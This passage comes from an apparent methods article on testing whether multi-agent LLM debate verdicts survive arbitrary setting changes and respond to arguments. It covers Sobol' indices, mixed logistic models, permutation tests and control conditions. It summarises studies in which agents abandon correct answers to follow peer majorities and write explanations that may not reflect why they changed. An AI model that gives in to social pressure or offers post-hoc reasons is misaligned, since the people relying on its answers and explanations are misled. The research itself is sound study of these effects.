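Doubling a variance gives the probability that two runs drawn at random disagree about A. If the observed rates are the true ones, two runs of the same specification disagree 31.5 percent of the time, and two runs of specifications drawn at random disagree 42 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement would therefore occur even if nobody changed a setting.

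Effects on a yes-or-no outcome look small when reported as shares of variance. Changing the panel shifts the survival rate by 35 percentage points but accounts for only 14.6 percent of the variance. Researchers should always report the difference in percentage points next to the share.

Sensitivity analysts usually express such shares as Sobol' indices. Zhang and Chen define an input's first-order index as the variance of the average output across that input's values, divided by the total variance. For the panel, it is 0.0306/0.21, or 0.15. This index measures the panel's average effect over the other settings and excludes its interactions with them.

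The total index includes interactions. In Rohr and Nardini's version, the analyst holds all other inputs fixed, measures the variance from the remaining input, averages this over all combinations of the others, and divides by the total variance. The variance between the two panels is 0.01 for each wording under O1 and 0.0625 for each wording under O2. The average is 0.03625, which is the panel's own variance plus its interaction with order. Dividing by the total variance gives a total index of 0.17.

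| Setting | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Speaking order | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Wording | 0.003 | 0.003 |

When a setting's total index is well above its first-order index, the setting's effect depends on other settings. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every setting involved.

The calculation must use survival rates rather than verdicts from single runs. If the researcher ran each specification once and applied the total-index formula to the verdicts, chance differences between runs would count as effects of whichever setting had changed. Wording would then have an expected total index of roughly 0.4, even though it has almost no effect.

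The indices also depend on which settings the analyst pools. Speaking order accounts for 2.3 percent of the variation within P1 and 16 percent within P2. For a claim about one panel, only that panel's figure is relevant.

A single choice can account for almost all the variation in results. In a pilot by Gao and Xiao, 150 AI agents independently estimated yearly trends in the same stock-market data. For trading volume, the choice between counting dollars and counting shares explained 95 percent of the variance between the agents' estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year overall, but at most 0.25 points among agents that had made the same choice. When a choice has a first-order index this close to 1, researchers can debate that choice and ignore the rest.

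### Removing the sampling noise

The variance between specifications is too high because it includes the sampling noise in eight rates, each based on only 20 runs. The sampling variance of one observed rate is about *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)/19, which averages 0.0083. The divisor is 19 because the spread within a sample of 20 slightly understates the true spread. The variance of the eight rates around their own mean includes, on average, seven-eighths of this sampling variance, or about 0.007. Subtracting it from 0.0525 leaves about 0.045, so the settings account for roughly 21 percent of the variation instead of 25.

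The same noise adds about 0.001 to the variance for each of the seven comparisons that eight specifications allow (three settings, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction). The variance for wording is 0.0006, which is less than that, so these runs provide no evidence that wording matters. They don't rule out an effect either, because the 95 percent interval for the 5-point difference runs from −8 to 18 points. The interval is 22 to 48 points for the panel and 12 to 38 for speaking order. Real data would also be messier than this example, where the three interactions involving wording happen to be exactly zero.

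### Mixed logistic models for larger grids

With 360 specifications and ten runs of each, a table of survival rates is mostly noise, and some combinations may be missing. A mixed logistic model estimates the effects from all the runs together. For specification *s*, it could be

log(*p*ₛ / (1 − *p*ₛ)) = β₀ + β_panel + β_order + β_wording + *u*ₛ

The left side is the log odds of A. The β terms are fixed effects, which the model estimates separately for each option. The last term, *u*ₛ, is a random effect that lets each specification deviate from what its settings predict. The model estimates only the spread of these deviations. If the spread is close to zero, the listed settings explain the differences between specifications, and if it is large, the model is missing interactions.

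The model also moderates extreme results. If a specification returned A in all ten runs, its observed rate is 100 percent, but the model estimates a lower rate, closer to those of specifications with similar settings.

Whether a setting should have fixed or random effects depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these two panels, their effects are fixed. If six people each wrote a set of persona wordings and the claim covers any competent wording, the six sets are a sample and their effects are random. A setting with only two options needs fixed effects whatever the claim, because two are far too few to estimate a spread. With several dilemmas, the model also needs a random effect for each dilemma, and another that lets the effect of speaking order differ between dilemmas.

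Interactions can look different on the log-odds scale. In the example, changing the speaking order lowers the survival rate by 10 points with P1 and by 40 with P2. It multiplies the odds of A by 0.38 with P1 and by 0.18 with P2. If the factor had been 0.38 for both panels, P2's rate would still have fallen from 72.5 to about 50 percent, a drop of 22 points with no interaction on the log-odds scale. Part of the difference between the panels arises because a rate near 100 percent moves less under the same proportional change in odds.

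The choice of scale affects the conclusion. With 160 runs, chance alone could easily produce the difference between factors of 0.38 and 0.18, but the difference between drops of 10 and 40 percentage points has an interval of 5 to 55 points, which excludes zero. How often the verdict survives is a percentage, so the researcher should convert the model's estimates back into survival rates and say on which scale any interaction appears.

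### Testing all the specifications together

Simonsohn and colleagues' joint test compares the real curve with curves from shuffled data. They designed it for specifications that share data. All the analyses of the hurricane names used the same storms, so one unusual storm could push hundreds of estimates in the same direction. The *Specification curve analysis (SCA) tutorial* (2019) suggests comparing the curves by their median effect, the share of estimates with the more common sign, and the share that have that sign and are statistically significant.

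In a debate grid, every specification has its own runs, so the results are independent and simpler tests would also work. The difficult part is choosing a null hypothesis, the statement that a test can reject. These four tests use the invented data.

| Null hypothesis | How to simulate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No setting matters | Shuffle the 160 verdicts among all specifications | A variance of 0.0525 or more occurs about once in a million shuffles |
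| Speaking order does not matter | Shuffle the order labels among runs with the same panel and wording | A difference of 25 points or more occurs about once in 2,000 shuffles |
| Wording does not matter | Shuffle the wording labels among runs with the same panel and order | A difference of 5 points or more occurs in over half the shuffles |
| A wins half the time in every specification | Replace every run with a coin toss | A wins 112 or more of 160 less than once in a million |

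Rejecting the first null hypothesis shows that the verdict depends on the settings, which weakens a claim of robustness if those settings are arbitrary. Rejecting the last one shows only that A has an advantage in at least one specification. A can still lose in others, as it does here in two.

A chart can show the first test more directly. A worked example on R-universe, a repository of software for the statistical language R, plots the observed curve with the middle and outer limits of curves simulated under the null hypothesis. In the debate example, shuffled curves would typically run from the mid-50s to the low 80s in percent, while the observed curve runs from 30 to 95.

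*Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) notes that the test of the median does not reject the null hypothesis when the true median effect is zero, even if some specifications have real effects. For example, if a speaking order raised A's rate by 30 points with half the panels and lowered it by 30 with the others, its median effect would be zero. Examining the variance between specifications, or testing each panel separately, would reveal the effect.

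The same paper warns that shuffling labels assumes the groups are equally variable, which the stated null hypothesis does not. This makes no difference when the outcome is A or not A, because groups with the same rate of A have the same variance. It can matter when agents rate the options, because a setting might make the ratings more extreme without changing their average. The researcher should then state that the test concerns the whole distribution of ratings.

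Some choices in a debate study share data. For example, if a researcher applies three aggregation rules and two ways of handling deadlocks to the same 160 debates, each debate gets six strongly related verdicts. The researcher should then shuffle whole debates, keeping each one's six verdicts together.

### Why the share is not a probability, and how weights change it

A is the majority verdict in 75 percent of the specifications. This share measures how stable the verdict is, but it can't be read as the probability that A is right, because the calculation uses no information about which answer is right. If the base model leans towards A whatever the personas argue, every specification will return A, and the share will be 100 percent even if A is wrong. To estimate the probability that A is right from its stability, a researcher would need to know how often stable verdicts are correct, which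 requires dilemmas with agreed answers.

Even as a description of stability, the average survival rate depends on how the specifications are weighted. Counting every specification once gives each a weight of one-eighth, which treats P1 and P2 as equally good ways to represent the moral views. With weights *w*ₛ that add up to 1, the average survival rate is Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ.

| Weights | Average survival rate |
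|---|---|
| All specifications equal | 70.0% |
| P1 80%, P2 20% | 80.5% |
| P1 20%, P2 80% | 59.5% |
| O1 only, as in a hearing with a fixed order | 82.5% |
| P2 and O2 only | 32.5% |

The weights also change the sensitivity indices. If P1 has a weight of 80 percent, the variance due to the choice of panel falls from 0.0306 to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0196, although the two panels behave as before.

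There is often no correct set of weights, but the researcher can show which conclusions depend on them. If both speaking orders and both wordings count equally, the average is at least 52.5 percent however the two panels are weighted. If only panel P2 counts, the average falls below 50 percent when speaking order O2 has more than about 56 percent of the weight. Readers who have the eight separate rates can repeat this calculation with other weights.

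### A specification curve on language-model data

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) applied a specification curve to real answers from language models, though not to moral debates. He examined whether models score differently on safety tests when they work inside a scaffold, software that organises a task into several model calls. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers.

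The map-reduce scaffold had the largest effect, lowering the share of safe answers from 75.9 percent with direct questions to 68.6 percent. It splits a question into smaller ones, has separate calls answer them without seeing the original, and has a final call combine the answers.

Gringras's primary curve varies which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three options), and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe or is excluded, for a total of 18 specifications. A broader exploratory curve varies nine choices. An odds ratio below 1 means map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe answer.

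| | Primary curve | Exploratory curve |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 18 | 384 |
| Specifications that include map-reduce | 18 | 256 |
| Median odds ratio | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Odds ratio below 1 | 18 | 249 |
| Statistically significant fall in safety | 18 (100%) | 233 (91.0%) |

By design, 128 of the exploratory specifications do not include map-reduce and so cannot show its effect. Including them in the denominator, for a total of 384, would have given 61 percent instead of 91.

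The 18 significant results all reuse the same answers, so they are not independent confirmations. Leaving out one of six models changes only part of the data. Gringras had planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and 500 permutations, and lists the smaller curves as a departure from the plan. He also notes that the number of significant estimates is not itself a test of the curve. The primary curve does show that neither unreadable answers nor any single benchmark or model he left out can account for the fall.

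The result for another scaffold, in which a second agent criticises the first agent's answer, was much less stable. The main analysis found a small fall in safety (odds ratio 0.95), but 74.2 percent of the exploratory specifications found a significant improvement. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers about how settled the question is.

Gringras had also registered a mixed logistic model with a random effect for each question. He replaced it with an ordinary logistic regression whose standard errors allow for correlation between answers to the same question, and recorded the change. Both approaches account for the repeated use of each question, but only the mixed model estimates how much the questions differ.

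In his variance decomposition, the benchmark accounts for 15.1 percent of the variation and the scaffold for only 0.5 percent. The scaffold's interactions with the benchmark and with the model account for another 1.5 and 0.5 percent. These small shares include large effects in opposite directions. On questions that test whether a model flatters the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average over models rose by only 0.4.

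The decomposition leaves 77.6 percent unexplained. This is close to the 75 percent due to chance in the invented example, but it also includes differences between questions, because Gringras did not repeat each question many times under the same conditions.

A specification curve cannot reveal an error that all its specifications share. In a side test of ready-made agent software, a scoring program mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter and produced a false 48-point gap between two products. The corrected gap was 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, not from the curve. His primary curve also keeps the scoring method fixed, although he found elsewhere that a simple keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

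A stable effect can also have an unexpected cause. Map-reduce often removed the multiple-choice options before the separate calls answered. When Gringras restored the options on two benchmarks, four of the five models he tested recovered 40 to 91 percent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Measured safety fell in all 18 specifications, but much of the fall may come from the missing options rather than less safe behavior.

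### What a report must contain

Gao and Xiao found that published papers mostly did not mention the choices with the greatest power to overturn their conclusions, and that five of the ten papers gave an assurance of robustness that their own data did not support. A report on a debate should therefore give enough detail for readers to check such an assurance:

- The claim, the reference verdict, the rule for coding outcomes, and every departure from the registered plan.
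- The number of specifications planned, completed and failed, with the reasons for failure. Linde and colleagues point out that published studies rarely mention combinations that failed to compute.
- For every specification, its exact settings, the number of runs, and the count of each outcome, including deadlocks and refusals.
- The noise floor from repeated runs of the default specification.
- The average survival rate and the share of specifications that return the reference verdict, each with its denominator, threshold and weights.
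- Separate survival rates for each option of a substantive or disputed setting.
- The lowest survival rate, with the settings that produced it and the result of any fresh runs.
- A specification curve with an interval for each result.
- The effect of each setting in percentage points, with its interval, and every change to an arbitrary setting that reversed the majority verdict.
- The variance due to chance, to each setting and to interactions, with the sampling noise removed.
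- The formula of any statistical model, and for any joint test, the null hypothesis and what the researcher shuffled.
- The model versions, dates, prompts, code and full transcripts, including a sample that somebody has read to check the coding.

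## Testing whether the arguments changed the outcome

A verdict can survive every change of setting because the base model favored it from the start. Suppose nine agents share a base model that gives each of them a 70 percent chance of choosing option A. A majority will choose A in 90 percent of runs before any agent has spoken. A researcher who varies the speaking order and the persona wording will report a high survival rate. The transcripts will contain plausible reasons from all nine agents, even if those reasons did not affect the outcome.

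*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld et al., 2024) reported an early case in which agents given opposing political identities drifted towards the base model's own leaning as they debated, despite instructions to argue from their assigned side. When the researchers trained the model further to change its leaning, the agents drifted towards the new one, which is good evidence that the leaning caused the drift.

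Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this in groups of three copies, using three small open models in turn. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' correctness, the group is worth this many independent voters:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The effective number of independent voters among three copies falls from three to one as the correlation between their answers rises from 0 to 1. On questions where the first answers differed, copies that reconsidered alone for twelve rounds were worth 1.70 to 2.10 voters, while copies that debated were worth 1.02 to 1.07. Sharing a model and facing the same hard questions had already reduced the number by about one, and debate removed most of another voter. A unanimous panel of copies is therefore weak evidence that several lines of reasoning converged.

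Changing the base model or mixing several models only partly tests whether the arguments changed the outcome. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's Reddit debates, mixed pairs ended close to GPT's first verdicts, so the model least likely to change its verdict can determine the outcome. Models from different developers may also lean the same way because they learn from similar text. To test the arguments' effect, a researcher has to change what the agents read.

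### The control conditions

Every condition should start from the same saved first answers. The researcher then gives copies of each agent different material and asks each copy for a second answer.

| Condition | What the agent reads before its second answer | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-debate baseline | Nothing, because its first answer counts | The full debate | The debate as a whole, including the extra attempts |
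| Reconsider alone | A request to answer again | Baseline | A second attempt |
| Positions only | The others' verdicts | Reconsider alone | Knowing how the others voted |
| Positions with reasons | The others' verdicts and speeches | Positions only | The speeches, including their length |
| Positions with filler | The others' verdicts and neutral text as long as the speeches | Positions with reasons | What the speeches say |
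| Key premise removed | The speeches without one premise | Positions with reasons | That premise |
| Reasons attached to the opposite side | The same reasons with the opposite verdict | Positions with reasons | Whether agents follow the reasons or the verdict |

The baseline should use the debate prompt, because the prompt by itself changed many of Gemini's verdicts in the Reddit experiments.

The wording of the request to reconsider can also affect how often agents change their answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, agents changed 8.8 percent of their answers to difficult science questions when simply asked to answer again, and 16.7 percent when explicitly asked to reconsider. The wording should therefore be identical in every condition, and agents that reconsider alone should get as many rounds as agents that debate.

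As a control, Tennant and colleagues added a relevant consideration, which shows whether a model responds to the case. Removing a premise from a speech complements this control by showing whether the model responds to what another agent argued.

### Reconsidering alone, seeing positions and reading reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* makes the most complete use of the first four conditions. Five agents running on GPT-4o at temperature 0 answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. Their first answers differed on 1,048 questions, 1,040 of which had complete data. The researchers took each of the 5,200 first answers to those 1,040 questions through three conditions in parallel.

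| Condition | Answers changed | Individual accuracy | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsider alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Positions only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Positions with reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

The first two columns of figures cover the disputed questions, and the last covers all 4,900.

Agents changed 37 percent of their answers with no input from peers. A researcher who compared only the first and last answers of a debate would have attributed all of those changes to the discussion. The rate would be lower on questions where the agents agreed at first, because disagreement is a sign that the model is unsure. It also depends heavily on the base model. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent, so each model needs its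 own control run.

Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same after reconsideration, 960 (29.3 percent) changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only the positions, which the researchers call strict conformity. Another 487 answers stayed the same in both of those conditions but changed to a peer's answer when the agent also read the reasons. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another, so reading the reasons introduced errors about as often as it corrected them.

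The 29.3 percent figure may overstate the effect of positions, because each agent had only one chance to reconsider, and an agent that keeps its answer once might change it the next time. The total share of changed answers rose from 37.0 to 46.9 percent when agents saw the positions, so on balance the positions added about 10 points, and the reasons added about 4 more. A second round of reconsidering alone, run separately from the first, would show how many of the "stable" answers would stay the same.

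When agents reconsidered their answers alone, majority-vote accuracy rose from 76.2 to 77.35 percent, but input from peers did not raise it further. Accuracy was the same when agents read their peers' full reasons (95 percent confidence interval for the difference: −0.59 to 0.59 points), although the debates used 57 percent more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading reasons changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

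The same cancellation could hide changes in a moral debate. If reasons moved 107 runs to rule 2 and 107 away from it, the survival rate would be the same with and without reasons. The researcher should therefore compare the conditions pair by pair, starting from the same first ballots, and use repeated runs to estimate how many switches are due to chance.

The number of supporters had a much larger effect. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the peers' answers themselves and varied how many of the four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6 percent with no correct peers, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. If agents in moral debates behave the same way, changing a panel's members could change the verdict by shifting the number of votes on each side, without any new argument.

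### Separating reasons from length

Longer messages may persuade agents regardless of their content. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests this by holding a wrong answer fixed and varying how a single peer presents it. Its 500 cases came from questions on which agents had seemed easy to mislead, so the flip rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate.

| How the peer presents the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
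|---|---|---|---|
| As a bare position | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With generic text that does not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible but false reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the answer more often when generic text accompanied it, while DeepSeek adopted it less often. A researcher who tested GPT-4o without the generic text condition could mistake that increase for persuasion by argument. All three models adopted the answer more often with specific reasoning than with generic text, but length might explain part of this difference because the specific reasoning was about 100 tokens longer.

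Batra and colleagues took peers' messages apart instead. A third of their 2,400 questions concern values and moral judgment. One asks whether a school should separate pupils by ability from age 11, which raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom groups. The researchers showed an agent a disagreeing peer's final-answer line, the rest of the message, or both, and measured

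*m* = log *p*(*Y*) − log *p*(*X*)

where *X* is the agent's earlier answer and *Y* is the peer's. On values questions, the answer line alone raised *m* by 0.60 for the model Qwen3.5-9B, and the reasoning alone raised it by 1.39. These shifts multiply the odds of *Y* against *X* by 1.8 and 4.0. The reasoning therefore accounts for 1.39 / (0.60 + 1.39), or 70 percent of the two effects combined. The share was 68 percent for Gemma-4-E4B and 66 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

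This is the most direct evidence so far that reasons influence agents on moral questions. But a message that argues for separating the pupils probably still reveals its author's position after the answer line is removed, so the effect of "reasoning alone" may include some effect of the position. The reasoning is also much longer than the answer line, and the comparison doesn't control for this with filler text of equal length. A shift in *m* also may not change the answer if the agent strongly favored *X* to begin with.

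The apparent author of a message also mattered. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's text, unchanged, as the agent's own earlier opinion, the odds of the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds of that peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Names and descriptions should therefore stay the same across the control conditions.

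### Opinion questions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) studied 50 political and social questions. Groups of two or three agents stated their positions and then replied to one another, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Some groups used a single model, and others mixed models from one or several developers.

Tone had a large effect on how much agreement the agents expressed, but their positions hardly changed. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies and only 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Although the transcripts show agents conceding points or attacking one another, an agent's last answer matched its first in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons across the different groups.

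These agents look much steadier than the ones that changed 37 percent of their exam answers when reconsidering alone, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The exam figure covers only questions on which the agents disagreed, and the models and prompts also differed.

Qian did use filler of equal length, but to study how far models agreed with their own earlier statements rather than how they voted. Two open models rated this agreement once after a peer's actual argument and once after the neutral filler. When the two agents had just disagreed mildly, both models endorsed their earlier statement less after the argument than after the filler. For Qwen3.8-27B, the most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" after the peer's objection in 46 of 55 cases. The other model, Inkling, had ratings that changed less.

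The probability of the agent's chosen answer barely changed, rising by 3.0 points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for Inkling. The arguments therefore had an effect that length cannot explain, but it was too small to change most votes. The effect might matter more in a moral panel whose members are close to undecided, which is one reason to record ratings as well as votes.

### Changing an answer without changing position

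An agent that joins the majority may have accepted the majority's argument, or it may just be repeating the majority's answer. *Silent Dissent* investigates this with factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent has to work out that the country is Spain. After the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8 percent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

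The researchers then decoded the model's internal state just before the agent answered. They checked whether the original intermediate step ranked among the 100 most likely tokens more often than an unrelated one. In three of the four models it did, by 22 to 85 percentage points, even though the agent went on to give the majority's answer. In Llama the gap was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer.

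This does not prove that the agents privately disagreed, and the authors say that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A low reading is even harder to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer whatever they believed, the reading fell close to zero in three of the models, although nobody had persuaded the agents of anything.

Hiding the earlier answer also changed how often agents gave in, raising the rate from 8 to 89 percent for Qwen3.5-4B and lowering it from 90 to 71 percent for Llama. Whether agents can see their own first ballot may therefore greatly affect how a debate ends, so the control conditions must show or hide it as the debate does.

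*Silent Dissent* also includes something close to a premise test. In one condition, the peers stated the correct intermediate step but gave the wrong final answer, so their conclusion did not follow. The table shows how often agents gave in.

| Model | Wrong answer only | Correct step, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 8% |

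The number of peers and their conclusion were the same in both columns, so most of these models responded to more than the vote count. The messages also differed in length, and the researchers treat the comparison as exploratory.

The explanation an agent writes after changing its answer can also be misleading, because the agent may have chosen the new answer before writing any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had read their peers' messages but had not yet started reasoning in writing, and forced them to answer immediately. Of the agents that changed their answer in a debate, 49 to 65 percent already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 13 to 35 percent of those that changed it while reconsidering alone. A transcript in which agents mention reason R is therefore weak evidence that the panel picks A because of R. Removing R from the speeches is a better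 test.

### A model of debate without persuasion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe mathematically what happens when agents respond only to the number of votes. Each agent has a weight for every option and picks an option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it adds 1 to an option's weight for every answer it has just read in favor of that option. If the weights are *a* for option A and *b* for everything else, and *c* of the *n* answers favor A, the new probability of A is

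*p*′ = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose five agents start with weights of 6 for A and 4 for B, so each picks A with probability 0.6. Each then reads all five answers, including its own. On average, three answers favor A, and the new probability is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. If four answers favor A, the probability rises to 0.67, and if only two do, it falls to 0.53. The probability is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. It can change in any single debate, but its average across many debates stays at 0.6.

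The proof assumes that agents respond to votes and ignore the content of the arguments, so it cannot show that arguments are powerless. It also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true when identical agents all hear one another. Choi and colleagues offer the proof as an explanation for their experimental results, in which the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

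In those experiments, a majority vote on the first answers usually did about as well as debate. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone averaged 76.9 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 73.8 percent for the best debate format. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent. Debate sometimes did slightly better. When the agents had different professional personas, most debate formats scored 83.5 to 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for voting.

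Although the paper is about correct answers, its proof doesn't require A to be correct. The proof therefore also applies to rule 2 in the ventilator case, which gives moral debates a null hypothesis. If agents only count votes in this way, the average share supporting rule 2 should be the same before and after debate. The test must use that average share rather than the panel's verdict, because a majority rule can turn a small change in support into a large change in how often an option wins.

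A consistent shift would be evidence against this model, but the arguments might not have caused it. One agent that rarely changes its verdict, like GPT in the Reddit debates, is enough to pull the average towards its own leaning.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give another exception. They trained two models to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. If confident answers are more often right and carry more weight, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the example above, suppose each vote for A counts as 1.5 votes. A round with three votes for A and two for B then raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 10.5 / 16.5, or 0.64.

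On a set of difficult science questions, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33.5 percent with a majority vote to 35.0 percent, and to 36.1 percent when the researchers also chose a more varied set of first answers. Variety makes it more likely that at least one agent starts with the right answer but, unlike confidence, does not change how agents update.

The confidence result may not carry over to moral questions. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can check whether confident agents are right more often. Giving those agents more weight would move the panel towards whichever answer the model gives most confidently, which could be its original leaning.

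### A consistent shift on moral dilemmas

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a shift that is hard to explain by chance alone. Six models rated how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7, both alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds. In dilemmas involving direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, the odds of a higher rating were 1.8 times as high in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas involving indirect harm.

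All six models moved in the same direction. The effect was largest for Gemma 3 and was significant for GPT-4.1 only in groups of three. Groups of copies of one model therefore do not always reach the judgment that the model gives alone.

The reasons for the shift seem to differ between models. Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, a preference for inaction, and impartiality between strangers and familiar people. Earlier research found that human groups become more utilitarian because they give more weight to consequences. Some of the models instead gave less weight to norms, and others became more impartial. These patterns in the ratings don't show what happens inside a model, but they do mean that a multiverse analysis could find the same shift with six base models and still have no single explanation for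 it.

The study does not show that the arguments caused the shift in ratings. It compares agents alone with agents in groups, but those in groups also answered more times and were told to work towards a shared judgment. Either difference could have changed their ratings. A third condition, in which agents rate each dilemma six times with the group instructions but no messages from others, would help separate these effects from the effect of discussion.

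### Which controls exist for moral questions

| Condition | Questions with known answers | Moral or opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| No-debate baseline | Common | Common |
| Reconsider alone | Used with large samples | Used, but the main results pool moral questions with others |
| Positions only | Used, with changed answers counted | Used, with changes in probability measured |
| Positions with reasons | Common | Common |
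| Positions with filler | Generic text, but not of equal length | Equal length, but for ratings of an earlier statement |
| Key premise removed | A changed premise in factual questions | None known |
| Reasons attached to the opposite side | None known | None known |

The entries for moral questions rest mainly on studies by Batra and colleagues and by Qian. Claude Opus 5 wrote half of the 800 questions on values and morality in the first study, and the paper reports no independent human check. Qian used opinion questions, only some of which are moral. Neither study gave agents moral personas, and such personas might make agents harder to persuade.

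*Not All Flips Are Conformity*, *Silent Dissent* and Zhu and colleagues use only questions with known answers. Choi and colleagues use such questions in six of their seven benchmarks, and the seventh is about which of two replies people preferred. Known answers could make agents more likely to change their answers, because they can verify a correct argument, or less likely, because they remember the answer.

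### A version for the ventilator case

A researcher could use Zohny's study to test whether the legal arbiter's point about the lack of English authority for withdrawal moved the intensive-care nurse from rule 1 to rule 2. They could collect private first ballots from the nurse, keep the runs in which it chooses rule 1, place copies of it in each condition, and measure the share of copies that switch to rule 2.

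The table gives invented predictions for four simple explanations. In the filler condition, the nurse sees the arbiter's vote for rule 2 and neutral text of the same length as the speech. In the last condition, the arbiter makes the same legal argument but concludes in favor of rule 1.

| Condition | Base model leans to rule 2 | Nurse follows the vote | Nurse yields to long speeches | Nurse follows the legal argument |
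|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider alone | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positions only | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Positions with reasons | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Positions with filler | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Legal premise removed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Legal argument for rule 1 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10–40% |

All four explanations predict the same result for an ordinary debate (third row), so running more ordinary debates cannot show which is right. The last cell is a range because an agent that follows the legal argument might still switch to rule 2, or might ignore a speech whose reasons contradict its conclusion. Real results will probably reflect a mixture of the explanations. If 10 percent of agents switch when reconsidering alone, 20 percent with positions, 25 percent with filler and 40 percent with reasons, the content of the speech accounts for 15 of the 30 percentage points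 added to the rate for reconsidering alone.

About 100 runs per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 25 percent. This takes much less computation than 100 full debates per condition, because each run needs only one new answer from a saved transcript. The researcher should repeat the experiment with at least one other base model, because the rate of change differed so much between models that reconsidered alone.

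Removing the premise is the hardest part. If the nurse's base model already knows English law, it can supply the missing premise itself, just as the agents in *Silent Dissent* could work out an intermediate step that nobody had stated. The nurse might then switch just as often without the premise, even though the legal point caused the switch when it was included. To avoid this problem, the arbiter could cite an invented court ruling that appears nowhere else in the prompts, since the case is fictional anyway. One version of the speech would say that the ruling forbids withdrawal, another would say that it permits withdrawal, and a third would replace the mention of the ruling with a neutral sentence of the same length. Any other speech that mentions the ruling would need the same edit.

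This experiment explains only one agent's vote, not the verdict. If the nurse had stayed with rule 1 in Zohny's second debate, rule 2 would still have won with three votes, against two for rule 3 and one for rule 1. To test whether the arbiter's speech changed the verdict, the researcher has to run complete debates with each version of the speech, let every later speaker respond to it, and compare how often rule 2 wins.

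## How much invariance would justify calling an outcome argument-driven

To call an outcome argument-driven, a researcher needs evidence that the verdict stays the same when arbitrary settings change and that it changes when the arguments change in a relevant way. A survival rate, however high, does not show by itself that the arguments produced the verdict.

### Four combinations of stability and responsiveness

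Suppose a researcher reruns the ventilator debate under two speaking orders, with the legal arbiter citing an invented court ruling that either forbids or permits withdrawal. The table gives hypothetical figures for how often rule 2 wins.

| Panel | Ruling forbids, original order | Ruling forbids, reversed order | Ruling permits, original order | Ruling permits, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
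| Stable and responsive | 90% | 88% | 30% | 33% |
| Stable and unresponsive | 90% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Unstable and responsive | 90% | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Unstable and unresponsive | 90% | 45% | 88% | 47% |

All four panels look the same to someone who runs only the original debate.

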